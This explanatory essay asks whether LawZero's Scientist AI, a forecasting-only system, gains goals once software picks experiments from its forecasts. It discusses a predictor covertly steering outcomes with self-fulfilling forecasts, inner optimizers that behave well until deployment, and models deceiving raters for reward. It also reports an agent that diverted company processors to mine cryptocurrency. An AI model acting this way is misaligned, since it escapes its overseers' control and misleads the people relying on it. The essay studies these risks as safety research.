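# Does Choosing Experiments Give Goals to an AI Built Only to Predict?

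## A predictor that forecasts and a rule that picks experiments

A predictive AI system takes a question about the world and returns a probability. Weather models do this for rain, and language models do it for the next word in a text. For more than a decade, some researchers have proposed limiting very capable AI to prediction. They reason that the worst accidents they can foresee come from systems that pursue goals, and that a system that only forecasts would have none. The most developed proposal is the Scientist AI, designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which is now being built at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded.

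Science requires choosing experiments as well as making forecasts. If AI is to speed up research, the natural step is to let software choose the experiments using the AI's forecasts. The combined system then picks experiments for what they will reveal, which sounds much like having an aim. Whether this really is an aim, and which part of the system has it, depends on details that are easy to miss when people talk about "the AI" as a single thing.

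### One turn of the cycle

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes research as a loop. Several hypotheses fit the existing data, so the researcher looks for an experiment whose result would favor one over another. Someone runs it, the result joins the data, and the loop starts again. In the paper's version, the AI assigns a probability to each hypothesis and forecasts how each experiment would turn out. Software uses those numbers to propose informative experiments, which humans perform or simulate.

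The learned part of this loop is the predictor, which only takes a question with its context and returns a probability. For example, given "If this hypothesis is true and we run that test, will the result be positive?", it might return 0.9. Its developers control it through the data and the training objective. For the Scientist AI, they intend to use consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after people use its answers. But nobody writes the individual answers, which come from learned weights that nobody can simply read. This is why so much of the safety argument concerns the predictor.

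The selector is much simpler than the predictor. It takes the predictor's probabilities and a list of candidate experiments, and returns the name of one experiment. It chooses using a selection rule, a formula that gives every candidate a score (called an acquisition function in the literature on Bayesian optimization). A programmer writes the rule, and anyone with access to the code can read it. Ordinary code like this, which calls the predictor and controls how its outputs are used, is called scaffold.

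Control over the candidate list varies more. In *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2016), the scientist declares both the competing models and the space of possible experiments, and the computer then finds the best experiment with no further input. In open-ended science the list is too long to declare, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate network to generate experiments, which adds a second learned component to the loop.

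The proposed experiment then goes to a laboratory, where whoever runs it has the last chance to refuse. In the 2025 design, humans have this role, and the Scientist AI first screens out dangerous or unethical proposals. The result goes back into the data, and the developers decide separately whether to train the predictor on it.

### Scoring an experiment

The selection rule that matters most here is expected information gain. To define it one needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

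U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely hypotheses give exactly 1 bit. If one hypothesis is certain, U is 0. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it, where the average runs over the possible results y and weights each by how probable it is:

EIG(x) = U(before) − Σ p(y | x) · U(after seeing y)

The predictor supplies the probability p(y | x), which is the average chance of result y across the hypotheses, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is. Ouyang and colleagues write the expected information gain in a different but equivalent form, as the expected distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the beliefs held after the experiment and those held before.

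Suppose two hypotheses, H1 and H2, are equally likely given the data so far, and the candidate list contains three experiments. Each experiment comes out either positive or negative.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if H1 is true | Chance of a positive result if H2 is true | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.029 bits |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 bits |

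Before anyone runs B, the probability of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a positive result would raise the probability of H1 from 0.5 to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, leaving 0.469 bits of uncertainty. A negative result would raise H2 to 0.9 instead and leave the same uncertainty, so the expected gain from B is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The same steps for A leave the hypotheses at 0.6 and 0.4, with 0.971 bits of uncertainty, a gain of only 0.029 bits. C doesn't change the probabilities, so its gain is zero. The rule picks B because it has the largest expected gain.

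The predictor can forecast C's result best, but running C is worthless. B scores highest, although the predictor assigns equal probability to its two possible results. Given the same table, a rule that selected for easy forecasts would therefore choose C, while a rule that selects for information chooses B. The score also treats the two hypotheses the same, so swapping the labels H1 and H2 leaves every number in the last column unchanged.

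If B comes out positive, H1 starts the next turn with a probability of 0.9, so there is less left to learn. Another run of B has an expected gain of only 0.211 bits, but that is still more than the 0.011 bits expected from A, so the rule picks B again. The predictor doesn't have to change between turns, because the new result can go into the context of the next question.

Outside toy examples the rule seems to work, at least where scientists can write their theories as programs. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on two theories of how people guess the next flip of a coin after seeing four. One is that people assume the coin is fair, and the other is that they think it may be biased and learn the bias from the flips. After two heads and two tails, both theories predict an even split of guesses, so the experimenter learns nothing from showing people that sequence. After four heads, the fair-coin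 theory still predicts an even split, but the other gives heads a probability of 5/6, so a single guess provides some evidence about which theory is right. The group tested all 16 sequences with 351 participants, and the predicted information gain had a correlation of at least 0.857 with the actual gain in every comparison of theories they tried. They also used the rule to evaluate a classic hand-designed experiment on how people learn categories. It ranked near the bottom third of 933 possible designs of the same type, and the top-ranked design was expected to give about two and a half times as much information per participant.

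The formula assumes that one of the hypotheses being compared is true. If H1 and H2 are both wrong, B still scores 0.531 bits, and the laboratory may spend a month deciding between them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest treating all results as equally probable when the scientist doubts that the true model is in the set, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### What would make the system an agent

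Here, a system is goal-directed if it chooses its outputs because of the outcomes those outputs will probably bring about. Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness more formally, as breaking a symmetry by preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but on their account it gains one if its builders count one class double, even though it has no more contact with the world than before. A language model that has learned only the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but someone can use it in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into its input and acting on its output.

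Goal-directedness is one of three pillars of agency in this account. The other two are intelligence, meaning the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, and affordances, meaning the actions open to the system. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's recent non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), illustrates affordances with a scale, which can only display weights; a chess robot, which can move pieces; and a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code. All three pillars come in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them. The Scientist AI is supposed to score very high on intelligence and low on the other two.

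Agency is a matter of degree, and almost any software has some. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk by Bengio (2025), offers a rough way to measure it. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned.) In the board game Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough against a decent opponent, and a game takes around 100 such moves, so a player who moves at random wins with probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, about 660 bits, measures how much the player has to get right. Picking the best of three experiments once comes to about 1.6 bits. If the joined system in the running example is an agent, it is a very slight one, and the concern is what happens when the list of experiments grows, the system makes more choices, and the predictor becomes much better than its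 users.

Fornasiere and colleagues start from the idea that removing any one of the three pillars takes away much of the risk. The predictor supplies intelligence, the candidate list and laboratory supply affordances, and the selection rule supplies something that at least resembles a preference for ending up less uncertain. Joining these parts could put the missing pillars back, so the whole system may have all three even though no single part does.

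### From oracles to the Scientist AI

The idea of confining a powerful AI to answers is older than the Scientist AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analyzed an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this limited AI would be considerably difficult to control. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit that worked on AI risk. He complained that writers on oracles kept imagining an agent trapped in a box, with a goal of its own and humans trying to contain it. His alternative was "tool AI", modeled on Google Maps, which scores routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the user.

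Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs with two steps each. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a human, while the agent executes the action. In the running example, the parameter is expected information gain, so the tool prints "B, 0.531 bits" with its reasons, and the agent runs B. Others, first among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, disputed how much this difference in the second step matters.

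The post also contains an early form of the problem about experiments. Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool AI would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already something agents do. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data set as fixed. If more data would help, it can state openly what it suggests collecting and why, and people can let it skip steps of human review once experience in a given domain has shown those steps to work. His answer is sensible as far as it goes, but he concedes that human review may shrink over time and doesn't say at what point the tool stops being a tool.

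Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Scientist AI resembles the oracles. Their main addition is a way of training the system so that goals don't form inside it. Bengio says the idealized scientist behind the design is "like a theoretical scientist not an experimental scientist". It tries to understand the data and doesn't plan anything. Bengio then adds, almost in passing, "We can use that later for planning experiments."

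Fornasiere and colleagues consider two theories that fit all past observations equally well, as H1 and H2 do. They write that their system averages over both theories and seeks no experiment to decide between them. It has no drive to resolve the uncertainty, they say, and no channel through which a user could give it that drive. This is plausible as a description of the predictor alone, which answers 0.5 when asked about H1 and does nothing further. But a selector that takes in the 0.5 and outputs "run B" looks very much like such a channel, even if it leaves the predictor's weights unchanged.

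One reply is that the goals stay with the human who asks. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue roughly this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in response to the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments, gather information and adapt as it goes. They fear implicit agency, which is goal-directed behavior inside a trained model that its designers never specified. They treat explicit agency, in readable code around the model or in people's decisions, differently because someone chose it and someone else can audit it. On this view, the scientist wants to know whether H1 is true, the selection rule only encodes that aim, and the predictor has no part in it. The paper leaves the safety of agents built on top of the predictor to future work, so it identifies where the agency is but does not show that it is harmless there.

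The rival answer is that the joined system is an agent, whatever its parts are. Some of the best support for this comes from the Scientist AI's own designers. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn their non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the resulting observations. The experimental cycle follows these same steps, with the goal of finding out which hypothesis is true.

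## How the predictor is trained to have no stake in outcomes

In that scenario, users supply the goal. Training could also put a goal inside the predictor, and the selector could not correct for it, because it takes the predictor's probabilities as given. Suppose such a predictor gave experiment C a 0.99 chance of a positive result under H1 and 0.01 under H2, when the correct figure is 0.99 for both. The selector would calculate C's expected information gain as 0.919 bits instead of 0 and pick C over B. Anyone who audited the selection rule would find nothing wrong with it. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore concentrate on training the predictor so that goals of this kind are very unlikely to form.

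### How models pick up goals nobody chose

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces implicit agency to the two stages of training today's language models. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text that people wrote. People usually write for a purpose, so the model learns patterns of goal-seeking along with the facts. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs that earned a high reward more common. Human raters often give the reward, and Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a model can earn it by flattering or deceiving them. After training stops, the model keeps behaving as though rewards were still coming.

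LawZero's most striking example is a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. The incident fits the idea of implicit agency, but it doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. LawZero concedes a similar limitation in the laboratory studies it cites, which mostly find signs of unintended drives without tracing their source.

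Explicit agency is easier to locate. LawZero gives the example of a loop of ordinary code that prompts a model to keep acting until a task is done. The selector is another example. The 2026 design would put any agency a system needs into code like this and keep it out of the learned weights. To do that, it changes the training data and the training objective.

### Facts, claims and a fixed dataset

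The first step, which the paper calls contextualization, sorts the training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would enter the data as a true record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025.

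In the running example, suppose a published article concludes that H1 is correct. The data would record that its authors wrote this. Whether H1 is correct would be a separate, unobserved (latent) variable, and the predictor would have to assign it a probability as part of explaining why the article exists. Bengio and colleagues expect this to produce a predictor that explains what people write instead of imitating it. A single fact about H1 can account for the measurements and for many articles in several languages, so learning it compresses the data better than treating each article separately. The argument is plausible, but they list it as an assumption. They also give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and they rule out starting from a pretrained language model.

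The dataset then stays fixed for the whole training run. Training aims at a single target, the Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior P₀, which assigns a probability to every way the world might be before any data arrive and favors simpler causal explanations. Conditioning the prior on a dataset Dₙ of n records gives the posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The posterior, Pₙ, gives the probability that statement y is true, given the context x and the data. The training objective J measures how far the predictor, Q, is from the posterior. J(Q) is zero if Q matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. If the posterior probability of H1 is 0.5, a predictor that returns 0.6 incurs a penalty, and the penalty is the same whether that answer would win the laboratory a grant or close it down. The paper calls an answer honest if it follows the posterior, so an honest answer can still be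 wrong when the data are misleading. The paper also allows for error in training, since nobody can compute Pₙ exactly for such a rich set of hypotheses.

Consequence-invariant training bans rewarding the network for the effects of its released answers, whether explicitly or through less obvious feedback, such as saving several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts did best in use. If a laboratory runs experiment B, the result can be used only in a later training run with an enlarged dataset.

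The predictor also has no memory between queries, so its answer depends only on the current question and context. This makes a plan that spans many queries harder to carry out but not impossible, because the same weights produce every answer and could implement the same policy each time. In the experimental cycle, the scaffold also provides a memory by writing B's result into the context of the next question.

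A remaining difficulty is that the predictor's answers can affect what happens. If a laboratory reads that H1 has a probability of 0.5, it may decide to run B, and a good predictor should forecast that. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating every released answer as an intervention, a value the scaffold sets from outside. They write do(Q̃ = 0.5) for "suppose the system releases 0.5", where Q̃ is the released answer. Under that supposition, the predictor may change its forecasts about the future, such as whether anyone will run B, but not its beliefs about the past. Training does not reward or penalize the predictor for the effects of its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues, who describe a similar method, say that getting a network to evaluate such suppositions accurately is still an open problem.

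### Consequence-invariance as a symmetry

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses an example to show why training should ignore the effects of a predictor's answers. A footballer on Brazil's World Cup team predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The problem isn't the prediction itself but rewarding correct predictions from someone who can affect the result, which consequence-invariant training does not do.

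Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, because a ban on explicit rewards might miss a preference that enters some other way. Imagine a list of every possible world, each complete with its past and future. A reshuffling, σ, sends each world to one with the same past. It must be reversible, and it must preserve the prior, so that any event has the same prior probability before and after the reshuffling. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

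Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σy is the statement y translated by the reshuffling. In other words, if two futures share a past and the prior cannot tell them apart, the predictor must treat them alike.

A valid reshuffling can swap heads and tails in next year's toss of a fair coin, but not the positive and negative results of B. H1 counts as part of the past because it may have helped to cause the existing data, and if H1 is true, a positive result is nine times as likely as a negative one. The predictor can therefore still give definite forecasts where it has evidence. The symmetry only rules out favoring one future over another where the prior and the past give no grounds for doing so.

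The posterior provably has this symmetry. The proof takes one line: σ preserves the prior and leaves the data alone, so conditioning on the data gives the same number before and after the reshuffling. A partly trained network almost certainly lacks the symmetry, because its errors will favor some futures by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it only of the training process. If ν is the probability distribution over training runs and Qₜ is the predictor at step t, they require

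ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

This means that an update from one predictor to another must be exactly as likely as the corresponding update between their reshuffled versions. They argue that any objective that rewards a predictor for bringing about preferred outcomes would violate this condition. They have not shown that removing such rewards is enough to satisfy the condition, and they admit that it is hard to test from outside.

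### A random walk

To show what the symmetry excludes, the paper works through a small example. A number z starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each step, the system releases a probability that the step will go right, and the world responds to that forecast. The true chance of a step right equals the released probability, except that it can't fall below 1/4 or rise above 3/4. (The inequality printed in the paper would reverse the direction, but its conclusions need this version.)

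Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is then accurate because the system released it. A predictor with a hidden aim of bringing z to 3 could steer the walk without ever giving a wrong probability, by forecasting 0.75 whenever z is below 3 and 0.25 whenever z is above 3.

The relevant reshuffling swaps left and right throughout the future. It preserves the prior used in the example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give a step right at z the same chance as a step left at −z. Let b(z) be the forecast chance of a step right at z, minus 1/2. The condition is then b(−z) = −b(z), so b(0) must be zero. The table gives the chance of a step right that two steering predictors would forecast near the start.

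| Position z | Predictor steering toward 3 | Predictor steering toward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For the symmetry to hold, the forecasts at −1 and 1 must add up to 1, and the forecast at 0 must be 0.5. The predictor that steers toward 3 meets neither condition, so the symmetry excludes it.

The predictor that steers toward 0 passes. Under its forecasts, the walk would spend about 78% of its time within one step of 0, while a walk with even odds would be about 8 steps away on average after 100 turns. The symmetry allows this substantial control over an outcome because the mirror leaves 0 where it is, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. By the same reasoning, a predictor could push the walk toward 3 from the right of 0 and toward −3 from the left, as long as chance decided between the two.

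A second version closes the gap by adding more symmetry. The positions lie on a circle, and after deployment a random offset makes every starting position equally probable. Because no position is special, a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer toward any of them. How much protection this gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there and whether the predictor's queries can express them, which the paper does not analyze. Outcomes that matter to a laboratory, such as keeping or losing its funding, are unlikely to be symmetric in this way.

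The example also assumes that the predictor itself is symmetric, but the design only requires the training to be symmetric. Symmetric training could still produce a predictor that steers toward 3 or one that steers toward −3, and the two are equally likely if the random starting networks are as likely to lean left as right. The paper therefore needs a separate argument that steering predictors are rare.

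### The safety bound

That argument concerns a predictor with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harmful event specified by the designers, compared with giving no answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. Because the predictor estimates the harm from its own answers, dangerous answers would get through if it underestimated that harm.

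Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, releasing its answers raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that never answers. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) Their theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss J. R_shell is the largest share of randomly initialized networks in any band that are dangerous. Training may then raise the share of dangerous predictors within a band, and C_bad is the most it can multiply that share by. Averaging over the bands proves that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most R_shell times C_bad. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, that chance would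 be at most one in a million. But if C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on two numbers that nobody can compute directly.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 safety-critical turns for each. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 wrong judgments, all in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

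Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, the figure is misleading, because one set of weights produces all 10,000 judgments. A single bad generalization, such as treating slow psychological harm as no harm, could produce most of the errors together. Their appendix leaves room for this. It gives a finer bound for each band,

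share of dangerous predictors ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

where dΨ measures how rare dangerous predictors are in a neutral sample from the band. The other terms allow for what training adds (K), for a skewed starting distribution (K₀) and for the number of different error patterns that would lead to harm (N). With many possible queries, d is enormous, so dΨ should dominate. But Ψ can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can change a great deal at little cost in loss. A shared bad generalization could be just such a direction.

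C_bad should be small because no training signal points toward dangerous predictors, so training could favor them only by coincidence. To test this, the appendix proposes checking whether, among predictors with about the same loss, gradients and other quantities available to the optimizer predict which ones are dangerous by some proxy measure. If they do, C_bad may be large. Researchers could also search a narrow loss band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working system on which to run such tests at scale. Its first working products are expected in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

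The paper proves the symmetry of the posterior and the inequality itself. It argues, without proof, that both factors are small, that the predictor will learn the intended meaning of the statements in its data, and that training will bring it close to the posterior on the questions people ask. It also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if it relied on a perfect posterior. This is a substantial assumption, because the guardrail checks releases one at a time and small risks can accumulate. If it allowed each release to raise the log-odds of H by just under 0.1 and these increases added up, 100 releases could multiply the odds by about 22,000. A research program that acts on hundreds of recommendations would face this problem.

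Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a weaker result. If the predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows, and the guardrail is adequate for the posterior, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This weaker result doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way. Both results use the posterior's estimate of harm as the measure of danger, so neither covers a hazard that the dataset doesn't reveal.

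### Hidden optimizers and hidden knowledge

Critics of such arguments worry that training might build an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that searches for ways to reach some goal of its own and gives accurate forecasts only as a means to it. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with zero loss is identical to the posterior, so such a process could not distort its answers. Before training reaches that point, a harmful inner optimizer would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors on safety questions, and the bound already covers such patterns whatever causes them.

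*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, an essay on the same problem, accepts a version of the claim about perfect predictors but says it is difficult to tell whether a model is one. A goal-seeking process could do well on the training and validation data and sacrifice accuracy only in deployment. The 2026 design tries to prevent this by giving safety questions a minimum share of the training weight. But that minimum applies to the questions as a group, and 10,000 wrong answers scattered among billions would barely raise the loss. The reply to inner optimizers is therefore only as strong as the case that R_shell and C_bad are small.

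A related objection is that even a very capable model might not report what it has learned, which is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The design partly addresses this with a second learned component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language. Asked about H1, it might propose "the earlier samples were contaminated". The predictor would then give that statement a probability, which would feed into the final answer. A misleading explanation would raise the loss unless it fit all the related probabilities.

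Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't solve the problem, since the network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words. They argue that the bound holds anyway, because hidden knowledge can cause serious harm only through coordinated errors of the kind the bound covers. This argument is reasonable for catastrophes but less useful to someone choosing experiments. A single false forecast about C could waste a month of laboratory time without making the predictor dangerous by the paper's definition.

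### Where the guarantee stops

The safety argument covers only goals that might form inside a single predictor. It does not cover human misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Bengio and colleagues say that a scaffold may also call an untrusted agentic model, in which case the whole system may be agentic even though the predictor is not.

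Bengio also expects to build agents from the predictor. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that one can get a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by using the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He described an agentic Scientist AI as the next step after the guardrail and said that a modified form of training could give it the same kind of guarantees. The 2026 paper doesn't prove this claim about training.

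Outside the predictor, the paper requires the scaffold's code to use explicit, audited criteria at every selection step. These steps include deciding whether to release an answer, choosing among several forecasts that would each come true if released, and any other choice between candidate outputs. Acceptable criteria include the training loss, calibration on the fixed dataset, scores on a fixed set of tests, and the predictor's own estimates of harm. The requirement permits the guardrail, which deliberately selects answers for their consequences, because anyone can read the threshold it uses. *AI Safety* (2026) would add independent verification and operational controls across the whole system, and treats the Scientist AI as one component of it.

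The appendix extends the requirement to tools. A system may consult a database or run a simulation if this reduces the error in approximating the posterior for the current question, and if the result reaches the predictor only as context. Looking up an old measurement meets these conditions, but running B fits them less well. Its result is new evidence, which changes the correct posterior instead of helping the predictor approximate the one it already has. The appendix does allow the wider system to gather information under audited criteria, so the choice of experiments falls to the scaffold. The paper states a requirement for the scaffold but doesn't prove a theorem about it.

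Expected information gain seems to meet that requirement. It isn't among the criteria the paper names, but that list isn't exhaustive, and the formula is short, public and easy to check. An auditor could recompute B's 0.531 bits by hand from the predictor's forecasts. But an auditor who approves the formula still doesn't know which experiments it will select, because that depends on forecasts the predictor hasn't made yet.

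## How a fixed rule turns forecasts into purposeful choices

Many robots choose their movements with a calculation of the same form as the selector's. Without the detail about hypotheses, the selector's choice is

x* = argmax Σ p(y | x) · V(x, y)

where x is a candidate experiment, y is a possible result, and V is the value placed on that result. The sum runs over the possible results, and argmax returns the experiment with the largest sum. For expected information gain, V is the drop in uncertainty, U(before) − U(after seeing y). The selector therefore takes the action with the highest expected value under a learned model.

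The joined system is close to the classical definition of a rational agent. As Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025, decision theory counts something as a rational agent if it acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and picks actions that maximize expected utility. In the joined system, the predictor's probabilities serve as beliefs and V serves as preferences. Bengio and colleagues think that agency involves more than this, and they use the experimental cycle to illustrate why research may not need agentic AI. But they also say that agency is fundamentally about choice, which is the selector's only function.

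### A predictor joined to a planner

Engineers build systems of this kind under the name of model-based reinforcement learning. A well-known example is PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS trains five neural networks to predict how the state of a simulated robot will change after each action. These networks learn how the robot moves, but nothing about which movements are desirable. A fixed search procedure then tries many sequences of actions in the learned model and picks the one with the highest expected reward:

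argmax Σ E[r(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over a limited number of future steps. The robot performs only the first action in the highest-scoring sequence, observes the result, and searches again. The selector's formula is the same, but with a single step, experiments in place of actions, and V in place of r.

On a standard task with a simulated running robot, PETS matched Soft Actor-Critic, a strong method that learns actions directly, with an eighth of the data. Yet no part of PETS learns what to do. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, a 2026 paper on model uncertainty, defines planning methods by this feature. They have no learned policy and use the model to plan each action.

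*Dual-Frontier* (2026) states the equivalence formally. It treats a planner as an operator that takes in a model of the world and returns a behavior. If the planner recalculates after every observation while the model's parameters stay fixed, that behavior is a policy, meaning it assigns an action to every possible history of observations.

The experimental cycle meets this description because the selector recalculates after each result while the predictor's weights stay fixed. In principle, we could list the next experiment for every possible record of results, and that table would be a policy in the usual technical sense.

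Researchers differ over what to call such a system. Chua and colleagues describe the planning part of PETS as a controller, while Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan (2021) use "model predictive agents" in the title of their study of learned models combined with planners. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses "agent" for a system that designs experiments on an unknown dynamical system. The system's stated objective is to forecast new data accurately within a budget of experiments, with information gain as a more tractable substitute. Reinforcement learning researchers call almost anything that selects actions an "agent", so the name is weak evidence by itself, and the structure these systems share is better evidence.

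Unlike a typical robot's reward, which concerns something in the world such as how fast the robot runs, information gain concerns beliefs. Because the score treats H1 and H2 alike, it gives the system no reason to rig B in favor of a particular answer. But the score ranks a future in which the laboratory runs B above one in which it runs A, and those are different events in the world. The selector picks B because of what B will probably bring about. If the predictor gave B the same chance of a positive result under both hypotheses, the selector would pick something else. Choosing experiments for their predicted effects is enough to make the joined system goal-directed, though its goal is narrow.

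### Changing the aim but not the predictor

The running example shows which part supplies the goal. The table below applies four selection rules to the same forecasts.

| Selection rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0.029 | 0.531 | 0 | B |
| Expected information gain with a minus sign | −0.029 | −0.531 | 0 | C |
| Chance of a positive result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | C |
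| Chance that H1 ends at 0.8 or higher | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |

A programmer can move between these rules by editing V. To select for the chance of a positive result, the programmer sets V to 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise, and the selector switches from B to C. The predictor still gives the same answers to the same questions. Bengio and colleagues describe having a goal as an arbitrary choice between that goal and its negation. Here, adding a minus sign to V turns a system that seeks information into one that avoids it.

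The last rule is the most worrying of the four because at first it looks like good science. It also picks B, since neither A nor C can raise the probability of H1 to 0.8. If B comes out positive, that probability rises to 0.9. The information rule would then run B again. The rule that favors H1 now gives B a score of only 0.82, because a negative result would lower the probability to 0.5. It gives A and C a score of 1, because no result from either could push the probability below 0.8. The system therefore stops running the one experiment that could seriously challenge H1, and so biases its research without distorting any of its probabilities.

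Engineers make this kind of swap in practice. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PEARL, a successor to PETS designed to reduce emissions. PEARL first takes actions where its model's predictions vary most, to gain information. It then uses the model to find the action sequence with the highest expected reward. Chua and colleagues had suggested using the model's uncertainty to direct exploration but left this for later work.

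This supports Bengio and colleagues' 2026 view that agency can be located in readable code outside the predictor. It also shows that consequence-invariant training can do little about the joined system's aims, because the selector favors some outcomes whatever the predictor is like. Anyone who can edit V can change the aims of the whole system without retraining anything.

### What a readable rule leaves hidden

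An auditor who finds the H1 rule in the code can see that it is biased, which would be much harder if the same preference were spread across a network's weights. But the choice of experiment also depends on the forecasts, and the reasons behind those are much harder to inspect. The Scientist AI is meant to explain itself, but Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 that its direct answers, which are often more precise, would generally remain uninterpretable.

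Taking a maximum makes this problem worse. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that errors in a learned model are particularly troublesome inside an optimization process. A search for the highest score also finds scores that are high by mistake. Suppose the candidate list contains B and 1,000 experiments that are no better than A, and the predictor mistakes 1% of those for experiments as good as B. About ten poor experiments then tie with B at 0.531 bits. If the selector breaks ties at random, it picks a poor experiment about 90% of the time, even though the predictor is right about 99% of the poor experiments and the selection rule contains no error.

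Another weakness of information gain as a score is that it is calculated from the predictor's own updated probabilities. In PETS, a person writes the reward, and an observer can often measure it, for instance by timing the robot. If an overconfident predictor gave B a 0.99 chance of a positive result under H1 and 0.01 under H2, a positive result would raise the probability of H1 to 0.99, and the system would record a gain of 0.919 bits. With the correct forecasts, the probability would reach only 0.9 and the gain would be 0.531 bits. The gain in the laboratory's log would exactly match what the selector had predicted, so to discover the error, someone would have to check the forecasts against many results or find out by other means how often hypotheses rated at 0.99 turn out to be true.

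Engineers have some ways to limit the damage from model errors. PETS compares its five networks, which tend to disagree where data are scarce. But Chua and colleagues note that a network's own estimate of randomness can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, which can disrupt planning. A new experiment is often an unfamiliar input. Lutter and colleagues compared planning on learned models with planning on the simulator itself, which shows how much the models' errors reduce performance. *Dual-Frontier* includes a similar comparison. A laboratory can make this comparison in simulated tests, but not for the questions it is trying to answer, because it has no perfect simulator of them.

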